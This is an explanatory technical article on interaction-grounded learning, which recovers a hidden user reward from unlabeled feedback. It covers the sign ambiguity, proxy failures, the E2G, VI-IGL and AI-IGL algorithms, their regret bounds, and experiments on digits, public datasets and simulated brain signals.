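# Inferring user objectives from indirect feedback without numerical labels

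## Learning what a user wants when no score is given

Interaction-grounded learning (IGL) is a branch of machine learning for systems that act on a user's behalf and learn only from the user's reactions. Nobody scores the system or labels the reactions as good or bad. An IGL method uses the record of actions and reactions to estimate how satisfied the user was each time, then uses the estimates to choose better actions. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* and proved that a learner can solve it under certain assumptions.

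In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) worked with a recommender system that shows images to hundreds of millions of people. A person who sees an image can click on it, like it, dislike it, or do nothing. The aim is to show people images they are glad to see, but the log contains only these four reactions.

### Terms

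The *context* x is the information the system has before it acts, which here is the set of features that describe the user. The *action* a is the image it shows, and the *feedback* y is the user's reaction. The *latent reward* r is the user's actual satisfaction with the image, which the system never observes. In the simplest models, r is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not. Maghakian and colleagues use three values to distinguish users who ignore an image from users who resent it. A *reward decoder* is a learned function that turns feedback into an estimate of r. For example, it might return 0.7 for a click.

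A like or a dislike is *explicit feedback*, which the user means as a rating. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that the user did not mean as a rating, such as a click, the time spent on a page, or silence. Explicit ratings are scarce, so most services rely on implicit feedback. The distinction matters less for an IGL learner, because even a dislike is just one of four symbols until some assumption gives it a meaning.

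A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each context the probabilities of the available actions. It might show hikers a mountain photo nine times in ten and something else the tenth time. The value V(π) of a policy π is the average latent reward it earns. *Regret* is the reward lost over time compared with the best available policy π\*:

Regret(T) = T · V(π\*) − (expected total reward over the T rounds actually played)

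If the best policy would satisfy 30 of every 100 users and the current policy satisfies 20, regret grows by 10 per 100 users. IGL still measures performance by regret, even though the operator of a real system cannot compute it because the reward r is hidden.

IGL builds on the *contextual bandit*, a one-step learning problem in which the learner observes a context, picks an action, and sees the reward for that action only. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied it to the news box on Yahoo's front page. They set the reward to 1 for a click and 0 for no click, so an article's expected reward was its click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click. On a dataset of more than 33 million events, their algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored context. The reward did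 not depend on whether readers were glad they had clicked. IGL has the same structure, except that the designer does not decide what reward a click earns.

The last term is *conditional independence*. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one tells us nothing more about the other. Xie and colleagues (2021) assume that feedback is independent of context and action given the latent reward. In the image service, this would mean that once we know a user was satisfied, knowing who she is or which image she saw doesn't help us predict whether she will click, like or stay silent. This isn't literally true, since some people press "like" on everything they enjoy and others never use the button. Later versions of IGL relax the assumption, but they all keep some form of it.

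### How IGL differs from other kinds of learning

Xie and colleagues explain the setting with a table that has a row for each context and a column for each action. In supervised learning, the learner sees the whole table, so it knows which images would have satisfied each user. A bandit learner sees only one cell per row, the one for the action it took. An IGL learner also sees one cell per row, but instead of a number, the cell holds an object that may stand for a 0 or a 1. In their demonstration, the learner names a handwritten digit and receives a picture of a one if it is right or a zero if it is wrong, without being told what either picture means.

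Sorting the replies into clusters and then calling one cluster "good" fails in general, as Xie and colleagues show with ten versions of the digit task. In version 3, a correct answer brings a picture of a three and a wrong answer a picture of any other digit; in version 4, a correct answer brings a four, and so on. A learner that guesses at random is right one time in ten, so in all ten versions every digit appears equally often among the replies. A learner that looks only at the replies therefore cannot tell the versions apart. IGL instead learns from which replies follow which answers to which questions.

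Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a hidden reward, but from an expert's demonstrations. For the image service, it would need records of users picking their own images from the catalogue, and it would have to assume that they pick well. IGL instead learns from a log of the system's own actions and users' responses to them.

Training on human comparisons, a common way to tune chat assistants, also works without numerical scores. Raters look at two outputs and choose the better one, a model learns to predict their choices, and developers optimise the assistant against that model. Raters can be careless or easily impressed, but a vote for an output counts in its favour because they were asked which one is better. In IGL, nobody asks the user anything, and the system does not know whether a given signal is positive or negative.

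### Prosthetic arms and brain signals

The original motivation for the 2021 paper by Tengyang Xie, John Langford, Paul Mineiro and Ida Momennejad was a prosthetic arm that has to adapt to its wearer's control signals, rather than a recommender. When the arm moves, electrodes pick up the wearer's response as an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The arm and its wearer have no agreed meaning for these signals. The same is true of a robot responding to someone's personal hand gestures, or a smart speaker whose owner has her own way of sounding annoyed.

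Engineers usually learn what a user's signals mean through calibration. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, experiments of this type usually begin with a session in which the device makes errors at a controlled rate, around 20–30%, so that a decoder can learn how that person's brain responds to errors. Calibration takes time and has to be repeated, because signals vary between people and drift within one person. Patients with locked-in syndrome, who may be conscious but unable to move or speak, may have no way to label the examples other than these signals.

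Research on doing without calibration predates the name IGL. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) had a machine work out a task and the meaning of the user's signals at the same time. In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) tested the approach live with eight people. Each person watched a cursor move around a grid of 25 squares towards a target that only they knew, and silently judged every move right or wrong while an EEG recorded their brain activity. They could use the cursor without prior calibration. The test was modest, however, and the algorithm began with a complete list of possible targets. IGL doesn't need that list, but relies on statistical assumptions about the feedback.

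### Why good and bad can trade places

Some assumption is unavoidable. To see why, suppose the image service has only mountain photos and car photos, and consider two possible worlds.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied by mountain photos | 80% | 20% |
| Users satisfied by car photos | 10% | 90% |
| Who clicks | Every satisfied user | Every dissatisfied user |
| Clicks on mountain photos | 80% | 80% |
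| Clicks on car photos | 10% | 10% |

The two worlds produce identical logs, however many rounds are recorded, yet the right policy in one is the wrong policy in the other. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that every environment has a counterpart with the opposite rewards and the same observable data. It also describes a second obstacle. If the feedback only repeats the context and the action, it completely determines the reward in principle, but the learner gains no information from it because it already knew both.

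The true reward is *identifiable* if unlimited observations would be enough to determine it. Without further assumptions, the latent reward is not identifiable, and research since 2021 has not found a way around this. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends IGL from single actions to sequences of actions, but it also needs an assumption to distinguish a reward of 0 from a reward of 1.

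Demonstrations do not remove the difficulty, because the same behaviour can fit opposite preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, or prefer coffee and choose as badly as possible. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perverse reading, which is about as simple as the sensible one. Their argument is only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to write the explanation. They conclude that the inference needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply.

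The structure of the task sometimes provides the information missing from unlabeled feedback. Grizou and colleagues imagine an agent in a T-shaped maze whose user wants it to reach one end of the crossbar. After each move, the user sends a signal that means "correct" or "incorrect", but the agent doesn't know which signal means which. While it moves only left and right along the crossbar, two interpretations fit equally well. Either the user wants the left end and the signal after a leftward move means "correct", or she wants the right end and that same signal means "incorrect". The agent can resolve this ambiguity by moving up the stem. Because it already knows that the goal is at one of the two ends, it knows that moving up the stem is correct in either case. The signal that follows must therefore mean "correct", and the agent can use it to interpret the feedback it gets on the crossbar.

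In other cases designers bring in a fact about the signal. Iturrate and colleagues knew that brain responses to errors carry more power on average than responses to correct moves, so their algorithm favours whichever of two opposite interpretations gives the error responses more power. A signal whose relation to the latent reward is assumed in advance is an *anchor*, because it fixes the meaning of the other signals. The dislike button is also an anchor when designers treat it as negative. The 2021 IGL paper instead assumes that actions picked at random seldom satisfy anyone. The log cannot confirm any of these assumptions, and if one is false, the decoder may learn the reward with its sign reversed.

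### Proxies and three kinds of failure

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the one that matters. Standard examples are clicks and, more broadly, *engagement*, which is the measured use of a service through clicks, comments, viewing time and return visits. The output of a reward decoder is also a proxy, though IGL is designed to make it a better one. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Inferred rewards can go wrong in three ways, which have different causes and need different checks.

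**The decoder tracks the wrong variable.** In the extreme case, the decoder swaps good and bad completely, but partial confusion is more likely. When Maghakian and colleagues ran a decoder with only two reward states on their production data, the resulting policy sometimes maximised plainly negative reactions. Users ignore most images, so strong dislike is about as rare as strong approval, and a two-state decoder cannot distinguish them. This kind of error is present from the start, and asking a sample of users how they felt would expose it.

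**The gap between proxy and goal widens under optimisation.** The decoder may be accurate on the data it learned from but become inaccurate as the policy is optimised. Suppose that, for any article, 60% of the readers it satisfies click on it and 20% of the others do. The click rate is then 20% plus 0.4 times the percentage satisfied, so optimising for clicks does no harm, because the only way to get more of them is to satisfy more readers. An article that satisfies 80% of its readers gets a click rate of 52%. Now add an article whose headline makes 70% of people click out of curiosity but which satisfies almost none of them. A policy that maximises clicks will choose it over the 52% article. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* makes the same criticism of click-through rate, whose optimisation "naturally promotes clickbait". In the terms used above, conditional independence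 has failed, since the click now depends on the headline as well as on the reader's satisfaction. A survey taken before such headlines became common would not have detected the problem, so the check has to be repeated after the policy changes.

**The system changes the user.** The theory of IGL assumes a stationary environment, where each round's context comes from a fixed distribution and nothing the system does affects who arrives next or what they want. But real users come back, so a recommender could earn more satisfaction by shifting their tastes towards whatever is easy to supply, even while its decoder interprets every reaction correctly. Regret does not measure this shift, because it compares policies against one fixed reward function. Asking users is also less help here, since the system has changed the people who answer. For such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining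 manipulation as pushing people into situations where their own choices serve their reward badly. Applying this definition requires knowing the reward separately from the choices, and they argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal the reward.

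## Recovering a reward by comparison with random actions

Xie and colleagues' 2021 method learns a policy and a reward decoder together. It searches for a pair in which the decoder gives high values to feedback that follows the policy's actions and low values to feedback that follows random actions. If random actions seldom satisfy anyone, as the method assumes, a decoder that can tell the two kinds of feedback apart is probably detecting satisfaction.

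In the digit game from the previous section, a right answer produces a picture of a one and a wrong answer produces a picture of a zero. The latent reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value V(π) of a policy is the share of digits it names correctly, which is 0.1 for random guessing.

### Feedback that depends only on the latent reward

In symbols, the conditional independence assumption from the previous section is:

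P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | r)

The environment draws feedback at random from one of two distributions, one for satisfied users and one for dissatisfied users, and the latent reward determines which. In the digit game, a right answer brings a random picture of a one, whether the learner recognised a three or an eight. The two distributions may overlap. With a prosthetic arm, for example, similar EEG recordings could follow a good movement and a bad one.

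Under this assumption, a decoder ψ needs only the feedback y as input, and it outputs a number ψ(y) between 0 and 1. Let ψ₁ be its average output on feedback from satisfied users and ψ₀ its average output on feedback from dissatisfied users. The decoder's *separation* is the difference Δψ = ψ₁ − ψ₀. A decoder that returns 0.9 for satisfied users and 0.1 for dissatisfied users has a separation of 0.8. The separation is 0 if the decoder returns the same number for all feedback, and negative if its average output is higher for dissatisfied users.

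The policy does not affect ψ₁ or ψ₀. It can change how many users are satisfied, but not how a satisfied user reacts. The rest of the derivation depends on this, and it fails if the feedback also reveals the action or if users react in different ways. The next two sections cover these cases.

### Why maximising the decoded reward fails

The *decoded return*, written V(π,ψ), is the average output of the decoder ψ on the feedback that the policy π receives. The learner can't recover the reward by choosing both the policy and the decoder to maximize this value, because a decoder that always returns 1 gives every policy a perfect decoded return, including one that guesses at random.

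Banning constant decoders would not be enough. Suppose the decoder returns 1 for a zero and 0 for a one, and the policy always names a wrong digit. The policy then receives only zeros, so its decoded return is again 1. The correct decoder with a policy that is always right also gets 1, so the decoded return gives no reason to prefer it to the constant decoder or the reversed one.

Xie and colleagues (2021) subtract the decoded return of a policy π_bad that they assume to be poor. In principle, any policy with a known low value will do, but random play is the usual choice because it requires no knowledge of the task. The objective becomes:

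L(π,ψ) = V(π,ψ) − V(π_bad,ψ)

The subtraction breaks the three-way tie in the digit game:

| Policy and decoder | Decoded return of the policy | Decoded return of random guessing | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any policy, every picture counts as good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always wrong, a zero counts as good | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Always right, a one counts as good | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The reason becomes clear when we write the objective in terms of the latent reward. A policy with value V(π) satisfies that share of users, and the decoder returns ψ₁ on average for them and ψ₀ for everyone else. Therefore:

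V(π,ψ) = V(π)·ψ₁ + (1 − V(π))·ψ₀ = ψ₀ + V(π)·Δψ

The same formula holds for π_bad with the same ψ₀ and Δψ, because these do not depend on the policy. When we subtract one line from the other, ψ₀ cancels:

L(π,ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad))·Δψ

The first factor is the policy's true advantage over random play, and the second is the decoder's separation. The learner can't observe either factor, but it can estimate their product because both decoded returns come from feedback it has seen. The first factor is zero if the policy does no better than random play, and the second is zero if the decoder is constant, so L can be large only if neither factor is close to zero.

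The policy and the decoder could both do worse than chance, however, and L would still be positive because the product of two negative numbers is positive. With ten actions, a policy that is right 90% of the time and a decoder with a separation of 0.8 give L = (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.64. The best inverted solution with an equally strong decoder is a policy that is never right and a separation of −0.8, which give L = (0 − 0.1) × (−0.8) = 0.08. The inverted solution scores lower because random guessing is already wrong nine times in ten, so a policy cannot do much worse.

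### How bad random play has to be

With only two actions, the correct solution no longer scores higher than the inverted one. Random guessing is right half the time, so a perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5. A policy that is always wrong with a perfectly inverted decoder scores (0 − 0.5) × (−1), which is also 0.5. Collecting more data would only give more precise estimates of these two equal scores.

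We can find the general condition by comparing the two solutions. Suppose that for every decoder the learner considers, it also considers the inverted one, which returns 1 − ψ(y). The best and the worst available policy then compete with equally strong decoders, and the correct solution wins if

V(π\*) − V(π_bad) > V(π_bad) − V(π_worst)

Random play must be closer to the worst available policy than to the best one. This condition can fail even when random actions usually fail. Suppose an image service's best policy satisfies 30% of users, random images satisfy 20%, and another policy satisfies nobody. With perfect decoders, the correct solution scores 0.1 and the inverted one scores 0.2, so a learner that maximises L would choose the policy that satisfies nobody. The learner can't detect this error from the log, which shows only that feedback to the chosen policy differs from feedback to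 random images.

A learner can avoid this trap by first finding a decoder without deciding which end of its scale is good, then choosing the orientation that gives random play a decoded return below 0.5. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) does this. In the image service, random images have a decoded return of 0.2 under the correct orientation and 0.8 under the inverted one, so the learner chooses correctly. The method requires only that random play satisfies fewer than half of the users, however good or bad the best policy is.

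Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, state the requirement for each context separately. They assume that the expected rewards of the K available actions add up to at most some α below K/2, so random play satisfies the user less than half the time. They also assume that the best action has an expected reward above α/(K − α). For example, if random images satisfy a user 20% of the time, the best image must satisfy her more than 25% of the time. The game with two actions and one right answer fails the first condition because its expected rewards add up to 1, exactly K/2. Zhang and colleagues need these conditions to hold in every context because their decoder can differ from user to user. The 2021 method uses one decoder for everyone, so random play has to be bad only on average.

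Comparison with random actions is also uninformative in states where every action has the same reward. No policy has an advantage there and L is zero for every decoder, so the comparison can't show whether the user is content with everything or with nothing. This does no harm in a one-step problem, because the choice of action doesn't matter. In a conversation, however, the system needs to know the reward in such a state because its earlier choices determine whether it ends up there. In their 2026 paper on sequences of actions, Zhang and colleagues therefore require the designer to supply the reward for these states. For a chatbot that can only answer "I don't know", the designer might set it to 0.

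### Fitting the policy and the decoder to one log

E2G, the algorithm in the 2021 paper, has three stages. The learner first chooses actions uniformly at random for N rounds and records the context, action and feedback each time. It then searches for the policy and decoder that together maximise L on this log. It follows that policy for all remaining rounds.

The log contains only random actions, but the learner can use it to estimate the decoded return of any policy by giving extra weight to the rounds where the random action happens to be one that the policy would have chosen. With K actions, the estimate of L is the average over the logged rounds of

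(K·π(a|x) − 1)·ψ(y)

In the digit game, where K is 10, feedback gets a weight of 9 if the policy would have given the logged answer and −1 otherwise. Training therefore favors a decoder that returns high values for feedback on answers the policy would have given and low values for the rest.

Suppose the log has 1,000 rounds, of which 100 contain a right answer, and compare three policies:

- A policy that names every digit correctly matches the log in exactly the 100 rounds with a right answer. The feedback in these rounds is always a one, and in the other 900 it is always a zero. The estimate comes to 0.9·(ψ(one) − ψ(zero)), and a decoder that counts a one as good raises it to 0.9.
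- A policy that always names the digit after the correct one also matches about 100 rounds, all with a zero as feedback. The other 900 rounds contain 100 ones and 800 zeros. The estimate is 0.1·(ψ(zero) − ψ(one)), so even the best decoder for this policy can reach only 0.1.
- A policy that answers "three" to everything matches about 100 rounds too, with 10 ones and 90 zeros. This is the same mixture as in the rest of the log. The weighted terms cancel, and L is 0 for any decoder.

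The learner has to find the best pair without trying them all, but if it improves a pair in small steps, it can get stuck on the lower of the product's two peaks. The higher peak is where both factors are positive, and the lower is where both are negative. Networks usually start with arbitrary settings, so the initial decoder might by chance rate zeros slightly above ones. The quickest way to raise L is then to make the policy wrong more often, which in turn favours a still more inverted decoder. One remedy is to restart the search several times and keep the pair with the highest L, which requires no knowledge of the true reward.

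### Why clustering cannot replace interaction

Clustering the feedback first and then running an ordinary bandit algorithm with the resulting rewards would not work in general, although it would be simpler. This is because random guessing produces the same mixture of digits in all ten versions of the digit game described earlier.

We can calculate how well a single decoder does across the ten versions. Let ψ(0), …, ψ(9) be its outputs for the ten digits and S their sum. In version i, the digit i follows a right answer and the other nine are equally likely after a wrong one. The decoder's separation is therefore its output for the digit i minus its average output for the other nine:

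Δψ in version i = ψ(i) − (S − ψ(i))/9

Adding this up over all ten versions gives S − (10S − S)/9 = 0, so the average separation is zero for every possible decoder. For example, a decoder that returns 1 for a three and 0 for everything else has a separation of 1 in version 3 and −1/9 in each of the other nine versions. A cleverer clustering algorithm would therefore not help.

The learner can tell the versions apart once it also uses the contexts and actions. Suppose it is playing version 3. If it treats a three as good, a policy that names every digit correctly scores L = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it treats a four as good, the same policy scores −0.1, since it never receives a four. The best policy under that decoder is wrong every time, so it receives a four in one round out of nine and scores 1/9 − 0.1, or about 0.01. The scores differ because a policy that recognises digits can reliably produce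 threes in version 3, while no policy can reliably produce fours.

Clustering can still work in some cases, such as the original digit game. There, 90% of the feedback from random guessing consists of zeros, so anyone who knows that random guesses are mostly wrong could label the larger cluster as bad. But the clustering algorithm has to pick the right feature first. It might sort the pictures by slant or stroke thickness, which vary between writers and are unrelated to the answer. The comparison with random play does not reward such features, because no policy can make slanted pictures more common.

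### What exploration costs

Xie and colleagues (2021) prove that the regret of E2G grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, ignoring other factors. A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. The learner can lose at most one unit of reward in each of the N exploration rounds, so these rounds add at most N to the regret. In the remaining rounds, it loses reward because it chose its policy using a finite log.

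Let M be the number of policy–decoder pairs the learner chooses from. With high probability, its estimate of L is off by no more than about ε = √(K·log M / N) for any of them. K appears because only one random action in K matches what a given policy would have done, and log M appears because a larger choice of pairs gives chance more opportunities to make a bad pair look good. If ε is also small enough to rule out the inverted solution, the value of the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most 2ε/D, where D is the separation of the best available decoder. The total regret is then at most about

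N + 2T·√(K·log M / N) / D

A longer exploration phase increases the first term and decreases the second. Their sum is smallest when N is proportional to T^(2/3), and both terms are then of order T^(2/3).

Ignoring the other factors, regret is about 10,000 over a million rounds, or 1% of the reward per round, and about 100 over a thousand rounds, or 10%. Contextual bandit algorithms that observe the true reward can achieve regret of order √T, or 1,000 over a million rounds. The factor D also matters in practice. If brain signals are so noisy that even the best decoder has a separation of 0.1, the error from the same log is ten times as large as with perfect separation.

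E2G stops learning when exploration ends, which seems to waste later feedback. Zhang and colleagues compare an algorithm of this type with one that keeps improving its policy as feedback arrives. The second algorithm's bound has a √T term for learning the policy and a T^(2/3) term because the algorithm still needs a phase of uniformly random actions to build its decoder. For sequences of actions, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 bound grows faster, as T^(3/4), or roughly 32,000 over a million rounds. The algorithms may do better than these upper bounds, which hold only if the assumptions about feedback and random play are true.

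Random exploration also burdens users, since the method needs a period of actions that it assumes to be mostly bad. A wrong guess at a digit is harmless, but someone wearing a prosthetic arm would have to put up with random movements while the decoder learns. Existing logs can replace live exploration only if the earlier system tried every action often enough and its actions seldom satisfied people.

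### The digit experiment

Xie and colleagues (2021) tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using 60,000 training examples and 16 trials. They compared it with two learners that received more information.

| Learner | What it observes after an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | The correct digit | 90.6% |
| Contextual bandit | The true reward for its answer | 85.6% |
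| IGL | A picture of a one or a zero, with no stated meaning | 82.2% |

Accuracy falls by 5.0 percentage points when the learner sees a reward for one answer instead of the correct digit, and by another 3.4 when it isn't told what the reward signal means. Most of the gap between IGL and supervised learning therefore comes from seeing the outcome of only one action per image, which is a problem for any bandit algorithm.

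The experimenters built this game so that both of the method's assumptions are true. They chose the feedback pictures based on the reward alone, and random guesses are wrong nine times in ten. The result is evidence that the joint search can find the correct peak from realistic images, but it doesn't test whether human reactions meet the assumptions.

### Noisy feedback

Hu and colleagues repeated the digit game with sometimes misleading feedback, replacing a small share of the pictures with four kinds of noise. The simplest was a picture of the letter "t" after a right answer and "f" after a wrong one, which still depended only on the reward. The other three were digits that also depended on the learner's answer, the digit in the original image, or both, so conditional independence no longer held exactly.

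Without noise, E2G had an average accuracy of 82.2%, the same as in the 2021 paper. With noise in only 10% of the rounds, its accuracy fell to between 15% and 25%, not far above random guessing. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overlap between the two sets of feedback, since noise can produce a picture of a one after a wrong answer.

At this level of noise, however, the overlap is small. A decoder that returns 1 for a picture of a one and 0 for anything else still has a separation of about 0.9, and together with a perfect policy it scores about 0.8 on L. A policy that is right 25% of the time could not score more than about 0.24, even if every noisy picture raised its score. The correct solution therefore still has by far the highest objective value. The letter noise also preserves conditional independence, yet E2G reached only 25% there. A more likely cause is that training failed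 to find the higher peak or fitted chance patterns in the log. Hu and colleagues suspect that the joint training of several networks and their starting values cause the large variation in their results, and they note that the 2021 paper reported similar problems.

Their alternative, Variational Information-based IGL (VI-IGL), learns the decoder first and the policy afterwards. It uses *mutual information*, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Let R be the reward that the decoder produces. VI-IGL looks for the decoder that minimises

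I(Y; X,A | R) − β·I(X,A; R)

The first term measures how much information the feedback adds about the context and action once we know the decoded reward. This is zero if conditional independence holds and the decoder is correct, so the method uses the assumption as a training target. The second term, weighted by β, favors decoders whose rewards depend on the context and action over decoders that respond mainly to noise. Both terms have the same value for a decoder and its inversion, which is why Hu and colleagues need the separate sign check. Mutual information is hard to measure for images, so they train two more networks to estimate it.

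The table gives the average accuracy over 16 trials with 10% noise and β = 10:

| Replacement picture depends on | E2G | VI-IGL |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Reward only (letters) | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| Reward and answer | 21.6% | 73.6% |
| Reward and original digit | 15.4% | 72.1% |
| Reward, answer and original digit | 20.6% | 65.2% |

VI-IGL is much more robust on average, but a single run can still perform poorly, since its standard deviation in the noisy games is between 10 and 16 percentage points. The second term is essential. When Hu and colleagues removed it by setting β to 0, accuracy in the game without noise dropped from 81.6% to 55.7%. Accuracy dropped to 62.5% when they kept the term but let the decoder see the context and the action as well as the feedback. With 30% noise, the full method's accuracy was between 43% and 58%, depending on the type of noise.

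## When the reaction depends on what the system did

A driver uses one voice assistant for both music and directions. She says "next" when it plays a song she dislikes and "not again" when it sends her down the wrong road. She may be equally dissatisfied both times, but her words also depend on what the assistant did, which the 2021 method assumes never happens.

A decoder could still learn that both phrases are bad, but optimizing the 2021 objective may not produce that decoder. Users say "next" much more often to an assistant that only plays music than to one that acts at random, so a decoder that counts "next" as good scores well when paired with a policy that only plays music. The meaning of some words also depends on what the assistant did. After a song, "again" may be a request to replay it, and after a wrong turn it may be a complaint. A decoder that receives only the word has to give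 it the same value in both cases.

Xie and colleagues show the failure with a number game in their 2022 paper. The learner sees a digit from zero to nine and must name it. If its answer is wrong, the reply repeats the answer. If it is right, the reply is the next digit up, with zero following nine. A reply of six therefore means the learner was right if it answered five, but wrong if it answered six.

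A policy that is always right receives all ten digits equally often, and so does random guessing. Its score on the 2021 objective is 0 with any decoder. A policy that always answers five is right only once in ten rounds, but 90% of its replies are fives, compared with 10% under random guessing. With a decoder that counts a five as good, it scores 0.8. (The paper gives 0.9 for a similar pair, because its calculation treats the fixed answer as right every time. The conclusion is the same.)

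### Comparing rounds with the same action

The 2022 algorithm, action-inclusive IGL (AI-IGL), replaces the original assumption with a weaker one:

P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | a, r)

Feedback may now depend on both the action and the latent reward, but not on the context. For the voice assistant, drivers may react differently to a wrong song and a wrong turn, as long as all dissatisfied drivers react to a wrong turn the same way.

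AI-IGL sorts the log by action and learns a separate decoder ψ for each action. For example, in the rounds where the learner answered five, feedback of six always means "right". For each action, it also trains a predictor f, which estimates from the context alone whether the action will satisfy the user. The decoder uses only the feedback, so if the two agree, both probably reflect the latent reward.

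Agreement alone is not enough, because two functions that always return 0 agree perfectly. AI-IGL therefore also shuffles the rounds for each action, pairing each context with the feedback from another round. It looks for the predictor and decoder that agree on the real pairs and disagree on the shuffled ones, by minimising

L_a(f,ψ) = E_real[(f(x) − ψ(y))²] − E_shuffled[(f(x) − ψ(y))²]

where E is an average over pairs. Shuffling does not change how often f or ψ takes each value, so the squared terms cancel when we multiply out the brackets. What remains is −2 times the covariance of f and ψ, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Under the new assumption, context and feedback are related only through the reward, and the covariance becomes

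p(1 − p) · (f₁ − f₀) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀)

Here p is the share of these rounds in which the user was satisfied, and the subscripts 1 and 0 denote averages over satisfied and dissatisfied users. For the answer five, p is 0.1. A predictor that recognises fives and a decoder that counts a six as good have a covariance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.09. If the predictor responds to the slant of the handwriting instead, f₁ and f₀ are equal, so the covariance is zero.

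The objective compares real and shuffled pairs within the log of random play. Maghakian and colleagues instead describe the method as a contrast between the learned policy and all constant policies, which always take the same action. The two descriptions are related because the rounds in which random play happened to answer five look just like the log of a policy that always answers five. Constant policies matter more in the next step.

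### Choosing the sign for each action

Inverting both the predictor and the decoder changes the sign of both differences, so their product stays the same. AI-IGL therefore still needs a way to determine which end of each decoder's scale is good. Its technique of separating real pairs from shuffled ones comes from methods for discovering the hidden states of an environment. Swapping the names of two states does no harm in those methods, but swapping two rewards makes the learner optimize for the wrong one.

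AI-IGL solves this by assuming that every constant policy satisfies fewer than half of the users. For each action, it averages the decoder's output over the random rounds in which that action was taken, and inverts the decoder if the average is above 0.5. For the answer five, the algorithm keeps a decoder that counts a six as good, because it averages 0.1, and inverts the opposite decoder, which averages 0.9.

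This requirement is stricter than assuming that random play is bad on average. Suppose random songs please 20% of drivers, but one hit pleases 60%. The correct decoder for the hit averages 0.6, so AI-IGL inverts it and learns to play the hit to drivers who dislike it. The designer can avoid this by specifying in advance that the hit pleases most drivers. Xie and colleagues allow an action to please either a majority or a minority, as long as the designer knows which.

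The method also works only if the context predicts who will be satisfied. If 40% of drivers like a song but nothing in the context shows which ones, the predictor can't separate the two groups, and the covariance is zero for every decoder. A bandit algorithm with access to the rewards could still estimate that 40% of drivers like the song and compare it with other songs.

### What the guarantee requires

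Xie and colleagues prove that, with a large enough log of n random rounds, the learned policy's value falls short of the best one by at most about

(1/Δ) · √(K³ · d / n) + ε

K is the number of actions, and d measures how many predictors and decoders the learner chooses from. Δ measures how well the best predictor separates satisfied from dissatisfied users, and ε is the error an ordinary bandit algorithm would make on the same log if it saw the true rewards.

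Dividing the log by action increases the amount of data the learner needs. When the number of actions doubles, it needs eight times as many rounds to keep the first term constant, compared with twice as many under the 2021 bound. The log must also be large enough for the learner to get every sign right, which takes more data when some action satisfies close to half of the users.

The 2022 proof also assumes that a perfect decoder exists for each action. An action may satisfy a user one day and not the next, but the action and the reaction together must determine whether the user was satisfied. The 2022 guarantee lets feedback depend on the action, but unlike the 2021 proof, it doesn't cover cases where satisfied and dissatisfied users can react the same way to the same action.

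### Digits, public datasets and simulated brain scans

Xie and colleagues tested AI-IGL in three settings, and the table gives the average accuracy over 20 trials. The first column is for a contextual bandit that has access to the true reward.

| Test | True reward visible | 2021 method | AI-IGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit game, reply depends only on the reward | 87.6% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Digit game, reply also depends on the answer | 87.6% | 9.2% | 83.6% |
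| 271 public datasets | 58.0% | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| The 83 larger datasets among them | 58.4% | 11.9% | 50.1% |
| Simulated brain scans, 1% noise | – | 32.6% | 89.1% |
| Simulated brain scans, 5% noise | – | 33.8% | 76.6% |
| Simulated brain scans, 10% noise | – | 33.3% | 64.3% |

In the second digit game, the learner receives a picture of a digit in reply to its answer. The digit is three above the answer if the answer is right and three below if it is wrong, counting in a circle from zero to nine. The 2021 method does no better than guessing, while AI-IGL comes within four percentage points of the bandit. When the reply depends only on the reward, AI-IGL does as well as the 2021 method, so accounting for the action does not noticeably hurt performance with this much data.

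The public datasets come from OpenML, an online collection of classification problems. The feedback is a pair of numbers, the learner's answer and the true reward, so the decoder only has to learn that the second number matters. Even so, across all 271 datasets AI-IGL beats the best fixed answer by only about 10 percentage points (35.7% against 25.3%). On the larger datasets, with at least 70,000 examples, the lead is more than 27 points. This fits the theory that the method needs a lot of data for each action. The experiments also excluded datasets in which one answer was right more than half the time, which made the sign check safe.

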